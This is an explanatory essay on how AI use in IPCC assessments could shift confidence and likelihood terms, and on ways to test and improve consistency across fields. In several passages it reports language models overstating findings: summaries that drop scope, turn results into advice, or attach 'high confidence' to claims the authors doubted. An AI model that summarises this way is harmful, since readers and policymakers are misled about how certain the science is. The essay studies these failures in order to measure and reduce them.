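For now, author teams and support units choose their own methods within the existing procedures. One Working Group could screen its literature with AI while another does it by hand, and "high confidence" would depend on evidence gathered in different ways.

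In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026), including WGIII vice-chair Oliver Geden, point out that a comprehensive AI policy would need the consensus of all member governments. They set out options from a ban to compulsory use, and expect the IPCC to stay somewhere between the two. It could write criteria for comparing AI-assisted assessments with traditional ones. It could also prepare official datasets of its key statements and confidence language for training models. If it does neither, they fear that it will end up relying on whatever commercial tools IPCC authors happen to choose.

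They test these options against four imagined futures, which differ in how much of the work AI does and how far people trust it:

- **Rise of the agents:** AI agents search the literature and update draft chapters, and authors mainly check their work.
- **Superior truth machine:** people trust AI more than experts, and outside groups publish rival assessments of the same literature.
- **Anticipatory resistance:** AI only assists people, but distrust leads to restrictions, and authors struggle to read everything by hand.
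- **Public backlash:** any use of AI damages a report's credibility.

The first is the most relevant to confidence terms. Buck and colleagues warn that if most people get IPCC findings through a chatbot, the carefully chosen wording about uncertainty may become diluted. This could happen even if agents write none of the report, and some readers already put IPCC text through chatbots.

A complete ban on AI would also have drawbacks. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) compares the number of studies the IPCC cited with the number on climate change listed in the Web of Science database. The ratio fell from about 60 percent for the First Assessment to about 15 percent for the Sixth. IPCC authors may simply have become more selective. But the literature now doubles every five to six years, so a team that reads without AI will miss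 more of it with each assessment.

### One finding, from search to summary

Suppose a WGIII team wants to know whether home insulation subsidies reduce household gas use, and there are 60 sound studies on the question. Gas use fell in 42 of them, or 70 percent, so the team would probably rate agreement as "medium".

**Searching.** The team uses a classifier, a program that learns which papers are relevant from examples labelled by experts. Most of its examples were in English, and it misses 20 studies in Polish and Chinese, only 8 of which found a reduction. Of the 40 studies left, 34 (85 percent) found a reduction, so the team now rates agreement as "high", which may well raise the confidence level. No AI model has chosen or edited a confidence term, and the cities report's rules allow AI in searches.

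The error could also go the other way. A good multilingual search would find the Polish and Chinese studies, which authors searching by hand may never find. Al Khourdajie asks how authors should allow for a tool's biases when they judge the amount and consistency of evidence. The Guidance Note, written in 2010, doesn't cover this.

One of the 40 sources is a systematic review which concludes that subsidies "probably" reduce gas use in owner-occupied houses over the first two winters. The review follows GRADE, so "probably" means that the evidence is of moderate certainty. A model extracting findings into the team's spreadsheet writes: "Subsidies likely reduce household gas use." On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, which nobody calculated. The new sentence also omits the review's limits, so it seems to cover tenants and later winters.

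Assessment authors choose the confidence level, but AI may have affected the evidence they base it on. If three of their sources are AI-written reviews of the same 20 studies, they look like three more sources that agree, though they add no new evidence. Buck and colleagues cite a warning that AI could flood the scientific record with low-quality reviews, which would make such double counting more common.

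WGI could have a similar problem. *Experts* (Tandon, 2026), a Carbon Brief article in which ten experts describe how they use AI, lists overreliance on unverified results among the risks. Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office says in the article that one promising approach is to use AI to imitate or speed up existing climate models, since nobody has observations of future climates to train on. Projections could then take much less computing. But an imitation that agrees with the model it was trained on is not an independent line of evidence, even if it produces a thousand extra simulations.

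Time pressure adds to the danger. In its briefing, the IPCC asks how to keep authors from accepting AI output by default when there is too much of it to check. Special-report authors have already blamed lack of time for using confidence terms unevenly. If an AI draft already includes "high confidence", a tired author may leave it in without checking it.

An author who isn't a native English speaker might ask a model to polish a paragraph. The model might change "is expected to fall" to "will likely fall", and replace the second "medium confidence" with "moderate confidence" to avoid repetition. The first edit accidentally adds an official term, and the second replaces one with a phrase that has no official meaning. Both look like improvements in style, so a quick check could easily miss them.

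Forbidding this kind of help would be hard on many authors. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which non-native speakers needed 91 percent more time to read papers in English and 51 percent more to write them.

**Summarising.** The finished chapter contains two statements:

*Subsidies reduce gas use in owner-occupied homes (high confidence). The reduction lasts for more than five years (low confidence).*

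A reader asks a chatbot for the main point, and it answers, "Subsidies bring lasting cuts in household gas use (high confidence)." The chatbot has kept the official term but attached it to a claim that the authors doubted. This is worse than omitting the term, because the reader now has no reason to ask how sure the authors were, as they might if they saw no confidence level.

### People merge findings too

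The special reports did something similar when they combined several chapter findings into one broader claim with a single new rating. The new rating can be wrong even if every original term was correct. Suppose two findings are both "likely", each with a probability of 70 percent. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so the merged claim would be "about as likely as not". If they are related, the chance could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent, so a writer can't work out the new term from the old ones alone and has to go back to the evidence.

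IPCC authors can at least do that, because they know the studies and can argue about the new rating. The SPM cites the chapter sections that support the rating, and governments then question the summary line by line. This process doesn't guarantee a correct term, and the counts of the special reports don't show how often a merged rating was too high, but it does produce one official sentence that critics can check.

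A chatbot makes a new summary for each user. Buck and colleagues give the example of two policymakers who ask about melting permafrost and receive slightly different answers. Developers can reduce the variation by turning down a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. But as Buck and colleagues note, a model that misreads the report will then repeat the mistake every time.

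### How often summaries claim too much

The best-known measurement uses summaries of scientific papers. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries with the original texts. The summaries came from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways in which a summary could claim more than the original:

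- It left out who or how many the result applied to, so that "most patients in the trial improved" became "patients improve".
- It changed the past tense to the present, so that "reduced pain" became "reduces pain".
- It turned a description into advice, so that "the drug was effective" became "doctors should prescribe the drug".

Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

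Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for containing broad generalisations (95 percent interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain them, which overstates the result a little because odds are not probabilities. For example, if 10 percent of the human summaries had overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 35 percent of the models' summaries had, or 3.5 times the human rate.

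The three kinds of change also aren't equally bad. If a drug reduced pain in a trial, that is usually some evidence that it reduces pain in general, so switching to the present tense may do little harm. Turning a result into advice is much more serious, because advice also depends on costs, side effects and alternatives.

These results are as much a reason to worry about the claim in an IPCC finding as about the confidence term attached to it. The summaries were of ordinary papers, so the results don't show how often a model drops "medium confidence" or raises it to "high". The ten models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Current models may be much better, though the trend among those ten gives no reason to assume so.

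Al Khourdajie divides the weaknesses of language models into "addressable" ones, which better engineering can reduce, and "inherent" ones, which need rules and careful users. Simple factual errors are partly addressable, because a developer can give the model the IPCC's reports and make it answer from them. ChatClimate, a chatbot that works this way, is designed to keep the references and confidence levels. Al Khourdajie classes the difficulty of preserving scientific meaning, including the official terms, as inherent.

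That seems too pessimistic about confidence terms. Al Khourdajie also advises developers to quote key findings word for word and keep the terms attached. A tool that does this can't lose them, and a simple program could confirm that each quotation matches the report. Paraphrases are harder to check because someone has to judge whether the new sentence still makes the same claim. Models may keep getting better at that, so a developer would do better to measure each new model's error rate than to assume the limit is permanent.

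### Can a model rate the evidence itself?

The IPCC's briefing includes a table headed "What AI cannot do", and one of its entries is assigning confidence or likelihood ratings. It adds that better versions of today's systems will not remove these limits. (The members of the steering committee wrote the briefing, and the IPCC has not endorsed it.)

The entry claims that a person should answer for the rating and that models are unable to rate evidence well. The first is a sensible rule however good models become. For the second, the briefing cites research in which general models were overconfident and specialised ones struggled to reproduce the IPCC's reasoning. These results show that either the models tested or the test itself was poor, but not that every future model will be poor at the task. The briefing even lists "confidence calibration" in an earlier table as a possible job for small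 language models.

Medicine offers a better test, because GRADE breaks a rating down into separate reasons for doubt. In *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) trained a system to reproduce the GRADE ratings in Cochrane reviews, a large collection of systematic reviews in health care. They scored it by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of real problems that the system reported.

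| What the system had to judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias in the studies | 0.78 |
| Imprecise results | 0.75 |
| Conflicting results, indirect evidence or unpublished studies | 0.3–0.4 |
| Overall certainty, four levels | 0.5 |
| Overall certainty, two levels | 0.74 |

The system was much better at separating stronger evidence from weaker evidence than at choosing the exact level. It did worst on problems that often require comparing studies or knowing what is missing from the literature. IPCC authors face the same problems when they rate agreement.

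In a follow-up, the same group found that the system's accuracy and calibration varied a good deal between medical areas, which an average score would not have shown. The system was much less reliable on workplace health and safety, allergies and public health than on cancer, neurology, and pain and anaesthesia.

This purpose-built system predates the current generation of models, so its scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The differences between areas are more worrying. Evidence on workplace safety and public health often concerns policies and behaviour, as does much of the evidence that WGII and WGIII assess. If a newer model also does worse on such evidence, its ratings could be least reliable in the fields where IPCC authors most need help with the scales.

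Tayebi Arasteh's newer test on clinical claims doesn't settle the question, because it didn't give the models the evidence. A useful study would measure the models' agreement with experts separately for each medical area.

### One checker for every chapter

There is also a good case for using AI to check confidence terms. One program could apply the same rules to every chapter, which no editor has time to do, and past reports contain many inconsistencies it could find.

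| Slip | Where it occurred | What the checker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely" in its everyday sense | Land report, 2019 | Judge whether the authors meant a probability |
| "Robust evidence, high agreement" without a confidence level | Fifth Assessment chapters | Search for the phrase |
| Terms from two scales mixed together | Fourth Assessment | Compare each term with the official lists |
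| An evidence rating without an agreement rating | Special reports | Look for the missing half |

Only the first job needs a language model. An ordinary search could do most of the others, and could have twenty years ago.

The first job wouldn't require a very accurate model either. Suppose a report uses "likely" 1,000 times, 50 of them incorrectly. A model that catches 90 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct uses would flag 45 errors and about 48 correct uses. About half of its warnings would be false, but an editor would have to read only 93 sentences instead of 1,000, and the authors would still decide what to change.

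Nobody seems to have published a trial of such a checker on IPCC reports, though the guidance for the cities report lists quality control among the tasks for which AI tools exist. In the closest published work, researchers at SKEMA, a business school, used AI to search more than thirty years of IPCC reports for answers to the same questions. They used the model to organise the sources, not to supply expertise. They were studying the removal of carbon dioxide from the air and didn't check whether authors had used the confidence terms correctly.

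A single checker would also make the same mistakes everywhere. If it assigned "likely" a lower probability in statements it rated implausible, as some models do, WGIII's authors might receive more false warnings than WGI's and start avoiding the word even where they could support it.

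## How can consistency across domains be tested and improved?

To test whether a model's "likely" is equally accurate across fields, testers need questions with known answers. A confidence level has no known right answer, so to test whether it is assigned consistently, testers have to compare ratings of the same evidence. To test whether readers interpret the terms consistently, they need to run an experiment on readers. An assessment team could run all three tests on its human authors as well as on a model.

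### Scoring hedged answers by field

In the earlier example, a model's "likely" answers were right 80 percent of the time in physics and 55 percent in public policy, with 200 answers in each field. The 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two success rates is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. The margin is about 9 percentage points, so the long-run difference is probably between 16 and 34 points. With only 20 answers per field, the margin grows to 28 points and the interval runs from −3 to 53, so a tester couldn't rule out that "likely" is slightly more reliable in policy.

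Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. The table shows how many answers containing the hedge each field needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| True success rates in the two fields | Answers with the hedge, per field |
|---|---|
| 80% and 55% | about 50 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |

If a model writes "likely" in one answer out of ten, collecting 290 answers that contain the word takes 2,900 questions per field. For rarer hedges, grouping similar phrases into a few broad levels makes more sense than scoring each phrase separately.

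Sample size matters just as much when the tester checks a single field against the IPCC's 66 percent minimum for "likely". The success rate for the 200 policy answers is clearly below that minimum, but the same rate in a sample of 20 would give an interval of 33 to 77 percent, which is too wide to show whether the field meets it.

Testing many hedges at once creates false alarms. Comparing five hedges between every pair of four fields takes 30 tests, and at the 5 percent level one or two will look significant even if the model is perfectly consistent. The tester should therefore choose the main comparisons in advance, or repeat any surprising result on new questions. The questions should also have the same format and be about equally hard for the model in every field.

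Small samples don't explain all the shifts researchers have found so far. Liu and Cohan checked this by raising the minimum number of uses per hedge from 10 to 100. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the typical spread of a hedge's internal confidence across datasets was 33 percent of its average with either minimum. For Qwen3 32B, it rose from 16 to 17 percent.

### Swapping the subject

For assignment, the tester can describe a body of evidence once and attach it to different subjects. An invented profile might read:

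*Twelve studies address the claim. Nine support it, two found no effect and one found the opposite. Four are controlled experiments and eight are observational. No study lasted longer than five years.*

In one version the claim is that a coating slows corrosion, in another that warmer water stunts a seaweed, and in a third that a road toll reduces traffic. The model rates the evidence and agreement, then chooses a confidence level. If it assigns terms consistently, its ratings will be the same in all three.

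OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a similar case under fairness. A model asked to score two identical proofs of the Pythagorean theorem, one by Mike and one by Maria, should give them the same score.

But the subject of a study, unlike a student's name on a proof, can legitimately affect how much to believe it. Anyone who rates the toll claim already knows something about drivers and prices. The instructions should therefore ask raters to judge only the listed evidence, and the claims should be obscure enough that raters have few prior opinions about them.

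Suppose a model rates 100 profiles twice, once with a physics label and once with an economics label. It gives 70 profiles the same confidence level both times, 24 a higher level under the physics label and 6 a higher level under the economics label. If the label had no effect, the 30 differences should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur by chance about once in 700 tests, so the model evidently tends to give higher confidence under the physics label.

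A model's answers also vary from run to run, so the tester should repeat some profiles without changing the label. If the level changes in 10 percent of those repeats, some of the 30 changes are noise. When the test is given to people, each person should see each profile with only one label, chosen at random, because someone who sees the same profile twice will notice.

There seems to be no published test of whether people apply the IPCC's terms differently when only the subject changes. The survey by Kause and colleagues came fairly close by asking authors from different fields to choose confidence levels for the same combinations of evidence and agreement. But it named no subject, so it couldn't show whether the same person is stricter about economics than about physics.

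### Measuring agreement

A subject-swap test provides a summary of the evidence, but raters in a real assessment have to produce that summary from the studies themselves. Testing this step requires the kind of blind rating suggested earlier for AR7, in which experts and a model rate the same real findings.

Raters should not see each other's ratings, for the same reason that the Guidance Note recommends individual estimates before a discussion. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that estimates can become anchored to earlier versions, so raters should not see the level from the previous report either.

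The simplest measure of agreement between a model and a group of experts is the share of findings that both give the same confidence level. The table below uses invented data to compare a model's confidence levels with the experts' combined judgement on 100 findings from physical science.

| | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: low | 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
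| Experts: medium | 5 | 28 | 7 | 40 |
| Experts: high | 1 | 7 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 14 + 28 + 32 = 74 findings. Some of this would happen by luck. If the model handed out the same numbers of each level at random, it would still match the experts on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 36 percent of the findings. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

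κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.74 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36), or 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose the model also matches the experts on 74 of 100 findings about mitigation, but the model and the experts each rated 80 findings "high", 15 "medium" and 5 "low". Chance agreement is then 66.5 percent, and kappa is only 0.22. Raw agreement is the same in both fields, but in mitigation the model has shown little ability to tell strong findings from weak ones. The kappa estimate is also less precise, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.03 to 0.48, compared with 0.46 to 0.73 in physical science.

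This is one reason to choose similar numbers of findings at each level. A weighted kappa also helps, because it penalises confusing "low" with "high" more than confusing "medium" with "high". If an error of two levels counts twice as much as an error of one, the weighted kappa for the physical science table is 0.65.

Neither version of kappa shows whether a model's ratings are too high or too low. The ratings could be too high in physical science and too low in mitigation, and kappa could still be the same in both. The tester should therefore also report how many levels the model's ratings are above or below the experts', on average, in each field.

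### Asking readers for numbers

A reading test should present each confidence term in a full sentence, because context affects how people interpret it. Each reader sees sentences from one field and estimates the probability the author meant to convey. If readers' answers typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points, then with 100 readers per field, the difference between two fields' average answers has a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

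The test question has to be about what the author meant, because otherwise readers, and models even more so, will mix in their own opinion of the claim. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people take a 10 percent chance of dying more negatively than a 90 percent chance of surviving. If the test sentences on health mention deaths while those on energy mention savings, the result may reflect the framing rather than the field, so the sentences for each field should include both losses and gains.

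A tester should start a new conversation before asking a model what probability its wording expresses, so that the model can't repeat a number it gave earlier. The tester should also ask people what probability the same wording conveys to them, because a model may interpret its "likely" as 80 percent every time while human readers take it to mean 60 percent.

### What has been tested

Several remedies could help, but researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

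| Remedy | Evidence from people | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Official definitions | Small improvement in reading | Apparently none that compares fields |
| Numbers beside words | Modest improvement in reading | Tests of numbers alone, which also became less reliable on new datasets |
| Separate entries for evidence and probability | An inference from the IPCC's experience | None that compares fields |
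| Prompts about self-awareness | Not applicable | No clear gain across datasets |
| Lookup tables for hedges | Not applicable | Gains within a dataset; transfer tested between models only |
| Training | Not applicable | Gains, mostly for numbers |
| Explicit rules for rating evidence | Trials with IPCC authors | Promising results in medicine, uneven between areas |

### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy is to put a table of definitions in the prompt and tell the model to use only those terms. This should prevent stray phrases such as "moderate confidence" and give readers something to check against. But definitions can't correct a model's wrong estimate of its own accuracy. If a model estimates that its policy answers are 80 percent reliable when only 55 percent are right, it will follow the IPCC's table perfectly and still label those answers "likely".

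It would be safer for the model to give a probability and for an ordinary program to choose the word. The program would turn 72 percent into "likely (66–100%)" in every field, so the word would always match the number. The number could still be wrong, but testers can measure and correct one number more easily than dozens of phrases. Numbers also performed slightly better than hedges on new datasets in the 2025 comparison. The full procedure is still an inference.

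The IPCC's trouble with its two main scales suggests that a model should report evidence and probability separately. A record for the road toll might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The toll reduces peak traffic by 5 to 15 percent in its first two years |
| Evidence | Medium |
| Agreement | High |
| Confidence | Medium |
| Probability | None; the studies don't support one |
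| Limits | Large cities only |

The format must let the model leave the probability blank, as in this record. Otherwise the model will probably invent a number, much as most of the surveyed IPCC authors chose a confidence level where the Note asked for none. The format is easy for models. Duan and colleagues had their models return an answer, a list of the hedges in it and a short final answer as separate entries, and accuracy on school arithmetic was not significantly lower than with an ordinary prompt. This shows that structured hedging is practical, but it doesn't show that the hedges mean the same thing in every subject.

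A third kind of prompt encourages the model to pay attention to its own uncertainty. Liu and Cohan told four models that they were good at sensing how sure they were and had special access to internal signals of doubt. Earlier work had found that this "metacognitive" prompt brings models' use of hedges closer to how people understand them. The table shows its effect on consistency.

| Model | Error across datasets, ordinary prompt | With metacognitive prompt | Spread between hedges, ordinary prompt | With metacognitive prompt |
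|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.24 | 22% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 18% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.13 | 0.16 | 17% | 12% |

The error across datasets rose slightly for three of the four models and stayed the same for the other. The spread between hedges (the standard deviation of their internal confidence as a percentage of the average) shrank for all four, so "possibly" and "very likely" became harder to tell apart by how sure the model was. Liu and Cohan say in discussing limitations that the prompt can somewhat improve the results, but that is hard to see in these figures.

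They leave for future work the idea of showing the model examples of its own hedges, each matched to the internal confidence it usually goes with. This seems more promising than telling a model that it is self-aware, because the examples give it information about what its words have meant.

### Lookup tables fitted to past answers

If a model's way of hedging doesn't change, users can learn to translate its hedges with a table of weights. Duan and colleagues fitted such a table using a method they call VOCAL, which requires no further training of the model. On school arithmetic, the table raised the AUROC for GPT-4o's hedges from 0.41 to about 0.6.

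Their best result came from adding isotonic regression, a standard correction that converts scores to success rates without changing their order. GPT-4o's average calibration error on two arithmetic datasets and one medical dataset fell from 13.1 to 2.8 percentage points. Much of the improvement came from the correction, since it also brought six rival methods down to between 3.6 and 5.7 points. The researchers fitted and tested the correction on different questions from the same dataset, so the results are evidence about new questions in a familiar field.

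They apparently didn't test a table from one subject on another, and their two published tables for GPT-3.5 Turbo give some reason for worry. Suppose that it writes, "I'm not completely confident, but I think the answer is B." VOCAL averages the weights of the two hedges:

- With the medical table, the score is (0.003 + 0.908) ÷ 2 = 0.46.
- With the science table, it is (0.760 + 0.720) ÷ 2 = 0.74.

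A user who accepts answers above 0.6 would reject this one with the first table and accept it with the second. Some of the weights come from very few answers, so the true gap may be smaller, but both tables still need checking before anyone uses them for economics.

In the earlier example, someone who skipped that check and applied the physics figure to the 200 policy answers would expect 40 errors but get 90.

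The obvious fix is a separate table for each field, but that takes a lot of data. As a compromise, the tester can start from the physics figure and let the policy results gradually outweigh it. Suppose the tester has 20 policy answers with "likely", of which 11 were right, and counts the physics figure as 20 more answers, of which 16 were right. The estimate is (11 + 16) ÷ 40, or 68 percent. With 200 policy answers, of which 110 were right, it becomes (110 + 16) ÷ 220, or 57 percent, close to the true rate. Statisticians often combine data this way.

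A lookup table works only where someone can check answers. WGIII has few findings that a tester could score today, so the table would be hardest to build in one of the fields where the IPCC has had the most trouble with its scales.

### Training models to state their confidence

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues rewarded a model when people could use its text to make well-calibrated forecasts, and reported that the benefit carried over to scientific and biomedical questions. That goal suits assessments well because it treats a hedge as information for the reader. Much later work has trained models to state their confidence in short answers as a number.

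The standard way to train reasoning models is to give them a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is unsure then loses nothing by guessing, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead has the model state a confidence with each answer and adds a scoring rule to the reward. With the Brier score, the reward can be written as:

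reward = c − (q − c)²

Here q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 55 percent chance of being right. A model that states 55 percent scores 0.30 on average, one that states 80 percent scores 0.24, and one that states 100 percent scores 0.10. The scoring rule is called "proper" because stating the true probability gives the highest average score.

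*ConfTuner* (2025) applies a similar rule to the tokens a model uses to express confidence. It proves that the best strategy is to put all the probability on the token whose value is closest to the true chance of being correct. In principle, those tokens could be official terms with agreed values instead of numbers. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons as well as its confidence in the final answer.

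In theory these rewards should produce consistency across fields, because the best confidence for each question doesn't depend on its subject. But the incentive may be weak. Suppose the model assigns 67.5 percent confidence to all 400 "likely" answers in the example. Since 270 of the 400 are right, it looks perfectly calibrated overall, even though its confidence is 12.5 points too low in physics and 12.5 points too high in policy. If it learned to say 80 percent in physics and 55 percent in policy, its average reward would rise by only about 0.016. A developer who looks at the overall score could easily miss the problem, so developers should break down calibration results by field.

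The proofs also describe an ideal model answering questions like those in its training. If those questions are mostly mathematics and trivia, the proofs don't guarantee how the model will perform on questions about carbon taxes. This kind of reward can't be used in fields without known correct answers to score against.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a training method that needs no answer key. The method samples several of the model's answers to each question, measures how well they agree, adds hedges to match, and trains the model on the result. Since this requires only questions and the model, a developer could include mitigation policy as easily as trivia. The method also works directly on words, and could reduce the drift that Liu and Cohan measured. But it matches the model's hedges to its confidence, which may not match its accuracy.

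Fine-tuning seems to help with hedges as well as numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) finds that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated by default, and that improving them takes explicit prompts or fine-tuning. On one set of factual questions, its fine-tuned model estimated confidence better than strong methods that used stated numbers or compared repeated answers. An assessment would need the same result for each hedge in several fields.

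### Explicit rules for policy evidence

The IPCC's scales are poorly suited to research on climate policies. Researchers who want to know whether a carbon tax cut emissions usually can't run an experiment, so they compare the country with others that had no tax, and there may be only a few of those. Some studies measure fuel use and others total emissions. It is unclear whether eight such studies count as "medium" or "robust" evidence.

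Michael Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 Guidance Note, later worked with Miersch and colleagues on *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, which tries to make these judgements repeatable. It covers the quantitative studies that WGII and WGIII use of policies that have already taken effect. For policies without a systematic review to base the rating on, it offers intermediate steps for improving the rating. These steps matter because most policies probably don't have a good review.

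*Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports* describes related work that borrows from medicine. The work examined systematic reviews on mitigation and how the IPCC's report had used them, then tested and refined a framework with IPCC authors and other users. The paper concludes that structured ratings may help IPCC authors work more efficiently and make their reasoning easier to trace.

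Suppose a team uses fixed rules to rate the evidence on a policy's effect. The rating starts at "robust" if at least five sound studies compare places with and without the policy. It drops one step if the studies disagree about the direction of the effect, and one step if they all come from one country. Seven such studies of carbon taxes, all from Sweden and all showing lower emissions, would count as "medium" evidence. A second team could reach the same rating without knowing the first team's opinions, and a model could apply the rules too.

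Rules like these can make raters agree without making them right. If five studies share the same flaw, every team will call them "robust" and kappa will be high. Rules also have to suit the field, since a requirement for comparison countries makes no sense for ice core studies. The best test would have independent teams rate the same findings with and without the rules, then check whether agreement improves and whether the findings rated as stronger hold up better in later studies.

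The approach also only provides rules for quantitative evaluations. A WGIII chapter may need interviews with officials or projections of policies that no country has tried, and these rules won't help much with either.

### What developers ask of their models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to give everyday hedges fixed meanings in its public rules. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. They should use conversational words rather than percentages unless the user or developer asks for percentages. OpenAI suggests "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" for a best guess with a "decent likelihood of being wrong", but doesn't attach a probability range to any of them.

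That default is sensible for conversation, but it goes against the IPCC evidence that printed numbers help readers. An assessment team can override the default by asking for numbers.

Stakes create a less obvious conflict. OpenAI wants more explicit doubt when a mistake could do serious harm, and ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose the first four are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and a confident wrong answer loses 1 point in film trivia but 10 in medicine. The best strategy is then to hedge when the chance of being right is between 50 and 67 percent in trivia, and between 50 and 92 percent in medicine.

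A model that followed this strategy perfectly would be right more often when it wrote "I think" about medicine than about films, so it would fail a test of consistent accuracy by doing what its developer wanted. A model used for assessments should therefore choose its confidence term based only on the probability and warn separately about the consequences of a mistake.

OpenAI says that the Spec is a target as well as a description, and doesn't claim that its models already follow it perfectly. The August 2026 update included a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), but the notes mention no scale for hedges.

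Anthropic asks for calibration more directly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The company wants its model, Claude, to convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has. The document's section on honesty doesn't specify which words go with which level of confidence, so two versions of Claude could both follow it and use "probably" differently.

Anthropic also wants Claude's uncertainty to follow the evidence even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific bodies. That could cause trouble if a model summarizing an IPCC report replaced the report's "high confidence" with its own doubts without saying so. But the constitution allows Claude to answer accurately within a framework that is clear from context, for example by explaining what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot. A model can therefore report the IPCC's rating exactly and, if it disagrees, add its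 own view in a separate sentence.
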